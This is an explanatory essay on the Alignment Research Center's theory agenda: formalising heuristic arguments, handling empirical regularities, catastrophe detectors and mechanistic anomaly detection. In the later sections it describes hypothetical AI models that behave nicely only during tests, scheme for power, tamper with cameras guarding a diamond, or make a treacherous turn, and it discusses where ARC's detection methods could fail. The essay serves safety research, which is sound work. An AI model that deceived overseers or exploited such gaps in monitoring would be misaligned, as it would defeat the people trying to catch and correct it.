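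Hilton, who came from set theory, doesn't appear to have compared ARC's daily work with academic theory beyond his line in the 2023 advertisement, and Winer doesn't seem to have written about his own move from physics. Christiano does compare ARC with other sciences in *Returning to ARC*, but he compares what researchers believe, not how they spend their time. He argues that most working mathematicians and physicists already hold some form of the no-coincidence principle. When physicists meet a phenomenon they can't explain, they "throw grad students at it until it makes sense", whereas people in machine learning, he says, have no hope of explaining most surprising results any time soon. On this view, a physicist who joins ARC still looks for explanations, but of a much larger object.

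### Handing work to academics and to AI

By 2026, Winer thought ARC could give much of its work to academics who had never studied alignment. The estimation problems are easy to divide, because each kind of computation needs its own estimator and different academic communities understand different kinds. One person could extend ARC's methods to transformers, the networks behind most language models, and another could study Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A third might study an unusual system from condensed matter physics. Winer wrote that ARC still learns something important every time it builds an estimator for a new kind of network.

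In 2023, ARC had a few problems that outsiders could attempt, including the ones on matrix completion, but it described these as unusually self-contained and well-posed. Now a whole family of problems has that form. An outsider can tell whether an algorithm beats sampling without understanding Christiano's full picture, though ARC still has to judge whether the algorithm is mechanistic.

Some of the agenda is harder to divide up. ARC also needs to handle real-world inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, which follow no known formula. Winer wrote that within a few months this had gone from a problem nobody knew how to approach to a series of limited technical questions. These still required too much background to give to outsiders, but he thought ARC could fix that with some work.

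Winer gives examples of requests ARC could make, but none of results academics have delivered. Visitors and collaborators already do some of ARC's research. One post on ARC's blog credits six of them and ARC's own researchers by name, including Matolcsi. It appeared after his critique. ARC has also opened one of its problems to anyone through a contest it runs with AIcrowd.

Someone has to check the help that strangers offer. In the comments on Christiano's August post, one person who had worked on the contest claimed to have calculated exactly how often several of ARC's small test networks make mistakes, including one with 432 parameters. Christiano had just written in the same thread that explaining these networks would be a huge milestone. The commenter posted a long summary written by a language model but kept the code private, offering to show it to ARC's members, so other readers could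 not tell whether the claim was right.

ARC's own researchers now rely heavily on AI too. Christiano wrote in August 2026 that automating the group's technical work meant, for now, "researchers using extensive AI assistance". The automation lead he hoped to hire would build better tools, make the group's use of AI more systematic, and secure access to models and computing power. ARC also invites expressions of interest from automation engineers on its hiring page, but has no concrete timeline for whether or when it would hire any.

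Christiano didn't say which tasks the models do, how much time they save or how researchers check the results. He was more cautious about conceptual work. In the same post he imagined a period in which AI speeds up almost everything but its conceptual research remains "slop", optimised to look good in the short term, so that scarce human attention becomes an even tighter limit. If that also describes ARC, language models will help most with the estimation problems, which are already the easiest part to hand over, and much less with what Matolcsi went back to his room to do, which was to work out what an explanation is.

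## Why did a formal language for heuristic arguments not arrive?

In late 2022, Christiano thought the formal language would be one of the more manageable parts of ARC's plan. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, on ARC's blog, he called all three of the plan's challenges very difficult. But he had some idea why it should be possible to formalise explanations and to check which cases they account for, so he forecast significant progress on both within six months. He saw finding the explanations as the main risk because he had no similar idea why that should be possible.

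Christiano expected the search for explanations to take closer to 30% of ARC's research than 70%, largely because the search would be much easier to discuss once ARC had a better definition of what it was searching for. He also relied on a future definition to defend the plan against a sceptic who could say that ARC had hidden everything hard about alignment inside the words "find explanations". His best answer was that a formal definition would turn finding explanations into an ordinary search problem by providing a score that a computer could calculate.

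Six months later ARC had no such definition, and it still had none in October 2024, when Christiano and four co-authors called the central piece "an important and difficult open problem". "Significant progress" is too vague for the forecast to be simply right or wrong, but the forecast seems to have misjudged where the risk lay, because ARC got stuck on the step that was supposed to make the riskiest one easier to think about.

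### What the language had to capture

Mathematicians already use heuristic arguments, but informally. Twin primes are pairs like 11 and 13, which are both prime and differ by two. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but mathematicians generally find a short heuristic argument for this convincing. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses that argument as its first example.

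A whole number near *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same is true of the number two places further on. It is extremely hard to calculate the chance that both are prime, so the argument presumes that the two events are unrelated and multiplies:

1/ln *N* × 1/ln *N* = 1/(ln *N*)<sup>2</sup>

Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime, so about one in 85 should be the start of a twin prime pair, or roughly one pair in the next hundred numbers. There are actually four, which is more than expected but not implausible. The sum of these chances over all the whole numbers grows without limit, so by this argument the pairs never run out.

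Then someone points out that every prime above 2 is odd. If the first number is prime, the second must be odd too, and odd numbers are twice as likely to be prime as numbers in general, so the estimate doubles. Someone else points out that the chance that neither number is divisible by 3 is one third, rather than the four ninths it would be if the two were independent, which cuts the estimate by a quarter. After similar corrections for the larger primes, the estimate is about 30% above where it started.

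Some corrections completely invalidate the argument. The same multiplication predicts, with probability 1, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by one. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability of 1 accounted for chance, but not for the possibility that someone had overlooked a relevant fact.

A longer example in the same paper is Fermat's last theorem, which says that *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is more than 2. For *n* = 4, a first estimate gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Checking some small numbers by hand lowers this to 2.3%. Any solution can be multiplied up to give larger ones, so the cases aren't independent, and allowing for that lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Two facts about the spread of fourth powers then raise it to 1.7% and 2.2%.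 For *n* = 3, the first estimate is that a solution almost certainly exists, which is false. The estimate falls to zero only when someone notices a complicated identity that links large solutions to smaller ones.

A formal language would have to accept every one of these moves and reject bogus ones. Existing tools do only part of this. Number theorists often treat the primes as a random set that contains each number *x* with probability 1/ln *x*, but they decide informally which questions to use this model for. If they could freely add any known fact about the primes to the model, they could make it support any conclusion. Another tool, the logical inductor, is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by giving more weight to methods that have predicted well so far. It might learn to rely on arguments like the one about twin primes after many of them had succeeded,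 but it would not recognise a good one without that track record.

### A proof checker that guesses

ARC's model for the missing piece was a proof checker, a program that takes a formal statement and a supposed proof and reports whether the proof works. Christiano and colleagues wanted a "heuristic estimator", which would take a formal description of a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and would always return a number, its best guess given those arguments. Someone else would have to find the arguments. The estimator takes a set of them because no single argument is final. If Alice gives a reason to believe a claim and Bob gives a reason to doubt it, the estimator has to combine the two.

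They listed six properties that a good estimator should have:

- **Constants.** The estimate of a fixed number is that number.
- **Linearity.** The estimate of *aX* + *bY* is *a* times the estimate of *X* plus *b* times the estimate of *Y*.
- **Respect for proofs.** Anyone with a proof that a quantity is not negative can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate at zero or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
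- **Irrelevant arguments.** An argument that has nothing to do with the quantity leaves the estimate alone.
- **Order and repetition.** Shuffling or repeating the arguments makes no difference.
- **Presumption of independence.** If no argument links *X* and *Y*, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

The authors stated the properties about irrelevant arguments and independence only informally. They knew of no estimator that had all six properties, but they didn't prove that none could exist. They also didn't claim that having all six would be enough to make an estimator reasonable.

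### Where the properties collide

ARC's best candidate, an algorithm called cumulant propagation, had every property except respect for proofs. Its failure is easy to reproduce. Take three uncertain quantities *X*, *Y* and *Z*, each with average 0 and variance 1. (The variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average.) Suppose that *X* and *Y* tend to move together, with a covariance of 0.9, and so do *Y* and *Z*, but nobody has worked out the covariance of *X* and *Z*. The algorithm presumes that it is zero. Now estimate the average of (*X* − 2*Y* + *Z*)<sup>2</sup>. Multiplied out, the three variances contribute 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, the known covariances take away 3.6 each, and the unknown one adds nothing:

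6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2

But a square is never negative, so its average can't be either.

An obvious repair is to replace any such negative estimate with zero. Christiano and colleagues found this highly unsatisfying. It discards everything that went into the estimate, and a simple version of it breaks linearity, because the estimates for the parts still add up to −1.2 while the estimate for the whole is now 0.

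A better repair is to estimate the missing value from the other two. If *X* follows *Y* and *Y* follows *Z*, then *X* probably follows *Z* to some extent, and the natural guess is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The estimate then becomes 0.42, which is at least possible. So respect for proofs and the presumption of independence can be reconciled here, provided that "independence" means something subtler than assuming zero wherever information is missing.

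This is hard to do quickly for a large system. Filling the gaps in a table of covariances is a matrix completion problem, and in 2023 ARC offered bounties for work on such problems, but they were only a small part of the difficulty. For covariances, the 2022 paper describes a fix that slows the calculation by a tolerable amount. For relationships that involve many quantities at once, it offers none that avoids an exponential slowdown, which would make the method useless for anything the size of a neural network.

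Neyman tried a simpler setting, boolean circuits, in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). A boolean circuit takes in 0s and 1s, passes them through gates such as AND and OR, and outputs a single 0 or 1. The task is to estimate how often a random input produces a 1. A naive presumption of independence can fail even on very small circuits. The 2022 paper has a three-input example in which treating all the gates as unrelated gives an estimate of 47% instead of the correct 25%, because two of the gates share an input.

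Neyman's algorithm satisfies both linearity and respect for proofs. It writes down the constraints that these properties place on its estimates, including the estimates it would have given for related circuits, and then finds numbers that satisfy them all. This is good evidence that the two properties are compatible, at least for circuits. But the algorithm still doesn't reason sensibly. For example, an argument that contains no information can change its answer.

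### Looking for one more rule

If sensible-looking rules allowed a silly estimator, ARC may have needed another rule. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any it could predict.

Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without further information, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 through 9, so the estimate for the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. Once all twenty digits have been proved, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

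Suppose the estimator has only the first proof and someone asks what it will estimate after receiving the second. It should answer 90.5, its present estimate, because it has no reason to expect a move in either direction. In symbols, if *G*(*Y* | Π) is the estimate of *Y* given the arguments Π, and Π′ is some smaller part of those arguments, then

*G*(*G*(*Y* | Π) | Π′) = *G*(*Y* | Π′)

This rule copies a standard law about averages in probability theory and is hard to object to, but it is also hard to use. A programmer could satisfy it by cheating, adding a special instruction for when the estimator has to estimate its own output. And because the rule concerns the estimator's estimates about its own code, it doesn't directly determine the right answer to a simple problem, which is what someone designing an estimator most needs to know.

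So the researchers tried a version without the self-reference. They required that errors average to zero over a specified range of problems and that simpler estimates of the same quantity not predict them. They tested this on two problems and had difficulties with both.

One problem was to estimate the average product of several related random quantities. The researchers showed that using a weighted sum to combine two natural estimates in the required way is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting problems that computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can solve. They conjectured that a cleverer combination would not work either, but did not prove it.

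The other problem was the permanent of a square grid of numbers. Computing it means choosing one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplying the chosen entries together, and adding up the results for every possible choice. It can be estimated quickly from the row totals, the column totals or the overall total. Standard regression combines the three estimates into one whose errors average out as required, but the result is sometimes negative even when the grid contains no negative numbers. A grid of zeros with a single 1 can cause this. A more natural formula for grids without negative numbers multiplies the row estimate by the column estimate and divides by the overall one. Its result is never negative, but its errors don't average out.

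Even without these failures, the rule would have required choosing a range of problems to average over, and the authors saw no principled way to choose one. They concluded that they had no version of the rule they were satisfied with. They still thought it plausible that one exists and that, together with linearity and respect for proofs, it would determine a reasonable estimator.

Another obstacle, which none of these rules dealt with, was that people can choose arguments in order to mislead. Suppose a quantity is the sum of many positive and negative terms, and someone gives the estimator a correct calculation of all the positive ones. Christiano and colleagues didn't know whether the estimator should return that total or detect that the argument was one-sided. They suggested penalising each argument for the amount of calculation in it, an idea of Hilton's called surprise accounting. This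 would not stop a one-sided argument from skewing the estimate, but it would help a search favour short arguments that explain something over long ones that just calculate the sum term by term.

### Matolcsi's doubts

Matolcsi reported in 2025 that ARC had made the general language a lower priority, without giving up on it, and was concentrating on what mattered more immediately for neural networks. He had very serious doubts that anyone could create such a language. He pointed out that mathematicians have used heuristic arguments for a very long time and nobody has produced anything like a formal language for them. He thought creating one would be a revolution in mathematics. He found the prospect "truly frightening" and thought ARC's attempts had not got very far by comparison.

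That is a good reason to expect the job to be hard, but a weaker reason to think it impossible. By ARC's account, very few people had tried. The 2022 paper cites a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao as the closest earlier work. Tao stated the presumption of independence as a rule of thumb and did not try to build a formal system on it.

Matolcsi objected more specifically to the no-coincidence principle, ARC's conjecture that every surprising mathematical fact has a reasonably short explanation. If some of these facts have no short explanation, no formal language can supply one. He and his colleagues had looked at many famous theorems and conjectures and could nearly always find a simple heuristic argument. The worst exception was the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any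 two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC could not find a simple reason why it should be. Matolcsi said ARC was now more or less committed to believing that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed, and he called this an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda.

ARC had some evidence for its position. In 2022, Christiano, Neyman and Xu sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They guessed that an expert could find one for more than 90%. They warned readers not to take the figures too seriously because, without a formal standard, they were judging their own arguments.

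They expected that thoroughly investigating any unexplained pattern would very likely produce an explanation within months or years. The Hadamard conjecture seems to count against that prediction, but one exception can't refute a claim about what is very likely. Explanations also sometimes come late. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1 when divided by 4, and the researchers believe many decades passed before anyone recognised the heuristic reason. The difficulty is that a defender of the principle can always say that the Hadamard explanation is late too.

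Matolcsi admitted a similar problem with his own examples. He also doubted that two proven results, the Basel problem and Jacobi's four-square theorem, have explanations as simple as their statements, but said this was hard to judge without a formal language or a definition of simplicity. So neither side can properly test the principle until someone builds a formal language, and that language depends on the principle.

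A member of ARC's staff replied to Matolcsi in the comments under his post, giving a personal view. They thought the best case for the research was an intermediate goal, a formal framework good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. They basically agreed that even this was daunting, but still thought it a promising target because such a framework would probably be useful for something, much as a complete understanding of how networks compute would be. They wanted ARC to identify concrete points of disagreement and test them. In a later comment they no longer treated formalisation as the manageable step, writing that formal explanations looked at least as challenging as the problem that worried Matolcsi most, how to treat facts that a model has simply picked up from its data.

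### What ARC kept

In the 2024 paper, ARC's researchers credit the attempt with clarifying what an estimator is for, which is to merge several arguments while taking account of the information in each. The attempt also led them to change direction. Christiano and colleagues wrote that, "in light of the challenges", they were now interested in "activation modeling".

A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally on a given input. Activation modelling explains a network by describing statistically how those numbers vary over many inputs. The simplest version would fit a multidimensional bell curve to the activations of each layer in turn and use the result to answer questions about the network's behaviour. A computer could search for better descriptions by scoring them on whether the description of each layer is consistent with that of the next, and on how well the full description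 explains the behaviour in question.

This is much less ambitious than a language for all heuristic arguments in mathematics. An activation model doesn't have to deal with twin primes or grids of 1s and −1s. But bell curves are far too simple to explain everything a network might do, so ARC would still need a richer family of descriptions and a score that picks out the ones that explain the behaviour. The authors called these challenges "difficult but surmountable". They are also the old questions of what language an explanation can be written in and what makes an explanation good, restricted to neural networks.

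## Why was it hard to apply explanations to real models?

When ARC moved from general mathematics to neural networks, it no longer had to deal with the twin primes, but it faced a problem that number theorists don't have. Networks learn from data about the world, and some of what they learn has no further reason inside the network. For example, GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reason lies in the world, where a man of that name won the 2008 presidential election, an event with earlier causes of its own, but GPT-2 contains only a pattern learned from its training text. ARC's researchers call such a pattern an empirical regularity.

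In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda: Finding explanations* (2025), the first post of his sequence, Matolcsi called empirical regularities his biggest fear about the search for explanations. He had noticed that the team often set aside hard questions they couldn't resolve until they knew how to handle empirical regularities, but they had made little real progress on that problem either. He came to think it might be the central question of the agenda and the point where the project was most likely to fail.

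### Where to stop explaining

An explanation of a model can include some brute facts, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack". But if it can also include as a brute fact that the model behaves nicely in every test where the prompt asks it to, the explanation is useless for safety, because a model that only pretends to be nice during tests would fit it equally well. Matolcsi said ARC would have to draw a line somewhere between the two cases, and he knew of no good way to do it.

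ARC had anticipated part of the problem in *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, where it listed empirical regularities as a possible obstacle and wrote that a good notion of explanation should be able to deal with them. It expected to find them even in systems with exact rules, and gave the example of the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess. The rules of chess determine that value, but a network may have just tuned a number to match the average result of many games.

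In a long 2026 reply under Matolcsi's post, someone who wrote of being "back at ARC" acknowledged that the chess example made it harder to say which regularities need explaining. The writer was probably Christiano, who announced his return that August in *Returning to ARC*. If the value of a queen can go unexplained, the writer asked, why not "the model tells the truth"? ARC no longer accepts such exceptions. It now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system, and allows empirical regularities only where the data come from an unknown source. For example, an estimator should be able to work out that a particular chess model is 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen, and should do so more accurately than someone could by playing out many games. ARC can no longer attribute a failure to do this to empirical regularities.

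For real data, the 2026 reply no longer proposes drawing a line. ARC would learn facts about the training data, preferably as simple as possible, take them as given, and derive the model's behaviour from them by examining its machinery. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and a tiny set of the network's parameters can store it. "This model always behaves nicely when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts shouldn't select it. Some data has no simpler explanation. If someone picks a function at random and lists its inputs and outputs, nothing shorter than the list accounts for them. But a model that could scheme must have internal machinery for things like planning and memory, and what that machinery does can be calculated.

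The reply's position is clearer than the one Matolcsi knew, because it separates facts about the data from facts about the model. But it depends on a claim about simplicity that ARC has not yet tested. "Behaves nicely when asked" is only four words in English, and the argument works only if there is a formal language in which the same fact is enormously long. The reply's author thought ARC could test the idea fairly quickly once it could explain networks in purely computational settings, and denied that this was a "shell game". Still, this is the kind of postponement Matolcsi had complained about.

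### The danger of rediscovering gravity

While Matolcsi was at ARC, it planned to use a score to decide what needed explaining. A computer would search for an explanation while the model trained, with a budget set as a percentage of the training compute. The search would score higher for explaining important things, so it would find the easiest and most important pieces first. ARC hoped that by the time the budget ran out, the search would have explained every part of the model's behaviour that could hide deception. Matolcsi uses the term "capacity allocation" for the problem of using that budget well.

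The score would have to treat simple regularities almost as axioms, so that breaking them down further would not help the search. It would also have to make it easy to break down "the AI behaves nicely in tests" into "the AI wants power" and "pretending to be nice is a good way to get it", if that was how the model worked. Matolcsi did not see how to get from ARC's statistical descriptions of activations to a language that could do this.

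He gives an example in which the score goes wrong. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has no theory that connects them. By most ordinary standards, an explanation of the model would be better if it derived both facts from gravity. A score that rewarded such connections could lead the search to rediscover Newton's physics, which the model never learned. This can take arbitrarily more computing than training the model did, and the search might use up its budget before it reached anything relevant to deception.

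ARC could try to explain a model's thinking without explaining its picture of the world, but Matolcsi doubted that anyone could separate the two. Some of that picture also matters for safety. To estimate how often a signal to begin a coup will appear in deployment, ARC would want to explain what the model has learned about the situations it will encounter there. A model's thinking may also, like human psychology, be full of puzzles that even the model can't explain.

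So the score would probably have to reward only explanations of things that the AI knows. Matolcsi worried that this was naive anthropomorphism. ARC was then studying a small network that picks the second-largest number in a list, and he thought it made no sense to ask what such a network understands.

One commenter defended ARC's hope by pointing out that ordinary training already handles the same difficulty. A language model doesn't have enough parameters to memorise "apples fall down", "pears fall down" and every similar fact, so it has to compress them into something more general, while simply memorising that "Obama" follows "Barack". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights to lower the loss, makes these trade-offs without a programmer specifying how to treat each fact. The commenter hoped for a loss function over explanations that would run parallel to training and treat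 a fact as an axiom only to the extent that training did. Deception would then show up in the explanation. A deceptive model deceives on purpose, so "the model acts deceptively" follows from other things in the model and isn't an axiom.

Matolcsi replied that he was still unconvinced. He could accept that a preference for simple models, updated on data, allocates capacity well enough to learn about the world, though he remained very surprised that this works in practice. But he argued that this preference doesn't reliably rule out scheming, so an explanation has to do more. It must always uncover scheming, even when doing so neither improves the model's performance nor makes anything simpler, and it must use no capacity on the countless other details that are equally irrelevant to performance.

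Matolcsi's argument is stronger than the commenter's. The commenter shows that nobody needs to write an explicit rule for what counts as an axiom, which weakens the original objection. But training succeeds at tasks where the loss measures success. An explanation that contained only "it behaves nicely" would predict a scheming model's behaviour in training as well as one that also mentioned the scheming, and it would be shorter. The score therefore needs something that favours the longer explanation, and the comparison with training doesn't provide it.

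With the old estimator, *G*(*X* | π), someone had to decide which quantities *X* deserved an argument π. By 2026 ARC thought it could avoid this problem with a new estimator, *G<sub>m</sub>*(*X* | π), which also has a computing budget *m*. For a random network, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes a single π of roughly a trillion parameters will let the estimator answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes *n* bits to specify may need another *n* bits of advice. The search learns π during training to explain the model as a whole, so nobody has to choose the questions in advance. The estimator handles unimportant details by computing for longer, so they don't take up space in π.

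The drawback is that π must capture all the structure the network has learned. The reply's author admitted that the changes made the agenda look "a lot more ambitious" and moved the difficulty to its earlier steps. Matolcsi had called capacity allocation extremely hard because ARC had the resources to explain only part of a model. Under the new plan, ARC no longer has to solve that problem, but it must explain the whole model without using more resources than developers would accept.

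### Tools, people and goals

An AI's success at a task can depend on facts about the outside world, and nobody can extract all of them from the weights. If an AI solves 90% of a set of problems by writing and running code, part of the reason is that the Python interpreter works. If it searches the web, the reason includes what is on the web, and if it talks to people, the reason includes something about human nature. According to Matolcsi, ARC concluded that the best it could hope for was an explanation that would "know as much as the model knows" about these things.

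He never understood what such an explanation would explain. If it is allowed to refer only to what the AI believes about the interpreter, it seems to explain why the AI believes it will succeed, assuming the AI has such beliefs at all. ARC agreed that it wanted to explain why the AI actually succeeds.

The 2026 reply takes the second option. The explanation must include facts about the environment, such as that a calculator returns accurate results. ARC would represent these facts with the same flexible methods that machine learning uses, and fit them to predict various intermediate quantities. Capacity is still a question, because ARC has to decide which facts about the environment to learn. It would learn everything needed to predict the model's loss, on the grounds that the model learned by lowering that loss and could hardly have learned more. The author said this area had received less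 attention than the others, but felt fairly good about it. The author also expected that if ARC failed here, it would probably also have failed in a closed setting such as a Python interpreter.

Explanations that cite an agent's goal, which ARC's staff called teleological explanations, cause a related problem. Matolcsi expects to find food in a shop in the morning because the shop employs fairly competent people to stack the shelves, though he doesn't know where they buy the food or how they transport it. He argues that events in a world full of agents can't be explained concisely any other way, so a formal explanation of an AI's success would have to contain steps like this.

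Too large a step of this kind would ruin the explanation. In ARC's imaginary vault, an AI guards a diamond. "Its goal is to make the cameras show a diamond, and it is very competent" explains why the cameras show a diamond, but it fits an AI that tampers with the cameras as well as one that protects the diamond. The same problem arises if the AI hires people or designs another AI to do the job, since "they pursued the goal they were given" leaves out how they pursued it. Matolcsi never learned how large a step ARC would allow.

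The 2026 reply agrees with Matolcsi about the case where an AI builds another AI. The first AI, like people, would be uncertain whether the new one was aligned, and ARC doesn't promise that an aligned AI will solve the alignment of its successors. ARC would help automated researchers the way it tries to help human ones, by giving them good techniques. That is a reasonable limit on what ARC promises, but it doesn't address part of Matolcsi's worry. A model that hires someone to tamper with the cameras is itself misbehaving, and an explanation that stops at the hired person's goal would miss that.

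### Explaining from the first day of training

Running the search alongside training meant starting with pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge amount of text. Matolcsi thought pre-training probably still used most of the computing power. At that stage, the model has no task, such as guarding a vault, in which it could cause a catastrophe. ARC's answer was to explain why the model predicts text well, in a form general enough that a little more work during later training would turn it into an explanation of any particular behaviour.

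Matolcsi accepted that this was possible in theory. Pre-training produces abilities general enough that limited further training can turn them into specific skills, and an explanation of those abilities might be just as adaptable. He still found the prospect "very daunting", and wrote it down partly to let readers know that ARC was committed to it.

By the time ARC finishes its method, an AI company might no longer train models from scratch and might only refine a base model from 2024. Matolcsi believed ARC thought this could be fatal to its plan, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

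In his 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center, Winer explains why ARC can't just study the finished model. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn anything from the code except what the program outputs for each input. This is called indistinguishability obfuscation. If someone could scramble a network's weights this way, then in the worst case no analysis of the weights would reveal what the network was going to do. ARC hopes to get around this by recording each piece of structure as training adds it. The argument shows that an adversary could in principle hide a network's workings, but not that ordinary training does, so ARC needs to follow training from the start because it is committed to handling the worst case.

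### A slow judge of catastrophes

ARC's other idea for directing the search was to define a catastrophe first and work backwards. Matolcsi wrote that most of ARC's theoretical work in his last six months there assumed a catastrophe detector, a reliable procedure for deciding whether a proposed action is catastrophic.

ARC usually assumed a detector that was reliable but far too slow to run on every action. If the detector were as fast as the model, a developer could use it to block every bad action, and there would be no problem left to solve. Matolcsi found it "not entirely implausible" that someone could build such a slow detector. A developer might trust a weaker model *T* but not a stronger model *U*. If *T* can reason at great length about each of *U*'s actions, it may be able to judge them correctly. This assumes that extra time can make up for lower ability, and that *T* stays trustworthy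 during a very long discussion with copies of itself. Matolcsi recalled only a vague proposal for checking the second assumption.

ARC mostly wanted to learn from the easier problem of working with a detector, and then do without one. Together, *U* and the detector *C* form a larger system that takes in a situation and outputs "catastrophic" or "not catastrophic". ARC would try to explain why the output is so rarely "catastrophic". Tracing the output back through *C* should lead to the parts of *U* that matter, so the search could focus on those parts and ignore gravity.

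But nobody had a plan for doing the tracing. Matolcsi shows the difficulty most clearly in a special case called safe distillation, where *T* and *U* both answer the same yes-or-no questions, *T* slowly and *U* quickly. *U* almost always agrees with *T* in training but may later act against its users. The task is to detect when *U*'s answer differs from the one *T* would give, without running *T* and in about the time *U* takes to run. In this case, at least, it is clear what would count as misbehaviour. The task might also be possible, since *U* solves the same problems as *T* and the right answer could be somewhere inside it. As Matolcsi understood it, the vague hope was to match the parts of *U* with the parts of *T* that do the same job.

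He thought this clearly infeasible in the worst case. Suppose *U* is a strong chess network and *T* is minimax, which follows every line of play to the end of the game. They often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine a part of *U* that corresponds to a part of *T*'s search. He was hardly more hopeful about a *U* that answers in one pass through the network and a *T* that writes out long chains of reasoning. If the two can also search the web or consult people, the reason they agree depends partly on what is on the web, so it involves the empirical regularities that the detector was supposed to help ARC avoid.

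A commenter asked why ARC couldn't make everything formal. A neural network could serve as the detector, and another network, fed with random numbers, could generate the situations. "How often does this model cause a catastrophe?" would then be a purely mathematical question. But somebody has to train the generating network on real data, so ARC would have to explain that network instead. The commenter pointed out that this needn't take much more compute, because ARC's method was supposed to add only a small amount to the compute needed to train any network. Both sides agreed, however, that the generator would bring the regularities back.

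In the same discussion, a member of ARC's staff defended the intermediate goal of a formal framework for neural networks. Matolcsi asked for an example that would be useful without resolving the question of empirical regularities. After thinking about it and talking to others, the staff member wrote that Matolcsi was "basically right" and that no realistic alignment application could avoid the question, if only because any model worth worrying about learns from empirical data.

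The one exception they had found was estimating the chance of a rare event when both the inputs and the event had formal definitions. They didn't find it compelling because it would restrict ARC to formal questions, and ARC would have to explain only what was relevant to the event and leave out everything else the model had learned in order to lower its loss. It also wasn't clear that even a formal event could be explained without regularities. They still preferred to work out what an explanation is first, since that would make the other question more concrete, but agreed to give both some attention in parallel. This was a substantial concession to a critic from someone who still thought the research promising.

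### An alarm for the wrong reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) was one of the two main uses ARC had in mind for its explanations. When Xu discussed it on the AXRP podcast in July 2023, the host introduced it as a way to notice strange things happening inside a network, in the hope that this would warn of a "treacherous turn", when an AI that has been behaving well starts behaving badly. Nobody would have to know in advance what the bad behaviour looked like.

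The original proposal, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, returns to the vault and the problem of telling a safe diamond from a faked picture of one. As Matolcsi describes the test in a separate post on MAD, ARC would collect a large and varied set of cases in which the AI kept the diamond safe and nobody could have tampered with anything. It would then find an explanation of why the cameras show a diamond in all of them. Since the diamond really was there each time, the explanation should depend on its presence.

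In deployment, an algorithm would compare the model's activations in each new case with that explanation, and set off the alarm if they didn't match. Making this comparison was the third challenge in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 plan. The explanation might no longer imply that the cameras will show a diamond, for example because the AI is stealing the diamond openly in a situation where oversight no longer constrains it. Or the AI might have stolen the diamond and faked the picture, so that the cameras still show one but for a different reason.

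The alarm may also go off when nothing is wrong. Suppose the original cases contained no nanobots, and a robber now sends a swarm of them to grab the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond drops back into place without leaving the vault. Whether the alarm goes off depends on whether this counts as the diamond staying there for the usual reason. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any boundary would group this battle with an ordinary quiet night and still exclude camera tampering.

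Matolcsi's colleagues agreed that a test based only on past examples would probably raise a false alarm about the nanobots, but they disagreed with him about how strange an event had to be to cause one. Matolcsi feared that false alarms would happen constantly, whenever a robber brought an unfamiliar kind of drill, while the others expected them only for more outlandish events. He wasn't sure the disagreement was meaningful, because no one had an algorithm they could check, or any idea what one would look like. The staff member who answered him in 2025 said that false alarms were among the objections that worried them most, and that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve all of these objections.

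### Deleting half the actions

Because ARC wanted methods that work in the worst case, it needed to tell harmless surprises from tampering even if surprises were rare. Its proposal relied on half-finished tampering looking odd. If an honest AI plans to lock the vault and someone removes that action from its plan, the robber may get in, and both cameras will then show an empty pedestal, which is bad but consistent. If a dishonest AI plans to fake both cameras' pictures and someone removes half of the plan, one camera will show a diamond and the other won't.

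ARC would take a model that predicts what the cameras will show, give it different subsets of the AI's planned actions, and look for a subset that leads to contradictory pictures. Finding one would suggest that the plan involved tampering. A plan of 30 actions has about a billion subsets, but Matolcsi expected an efficient search could handle that many.

Matolcsi thought the idea was clever and might be useful in some cases, but he was less sure that it had much to do with explanations. If the plan were in English, anyone could delete half the sentences and see how the prediction changed. If people couldn't read the plan, researchers could still delete pieces crudely or add random noise to the AI's activations. Matolcsi supported such experiments, which people sometimes call "getting the AI drunk". A good explanation was supposed to provide a more principled way to choose what to delete,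 but as far as he knew, nobody at ARC had worked out how. He suspected that ARC had added the idea after seeing that the original version of MAD failed on unfamiliar events, and he asked anyone who knew the history to correct him.

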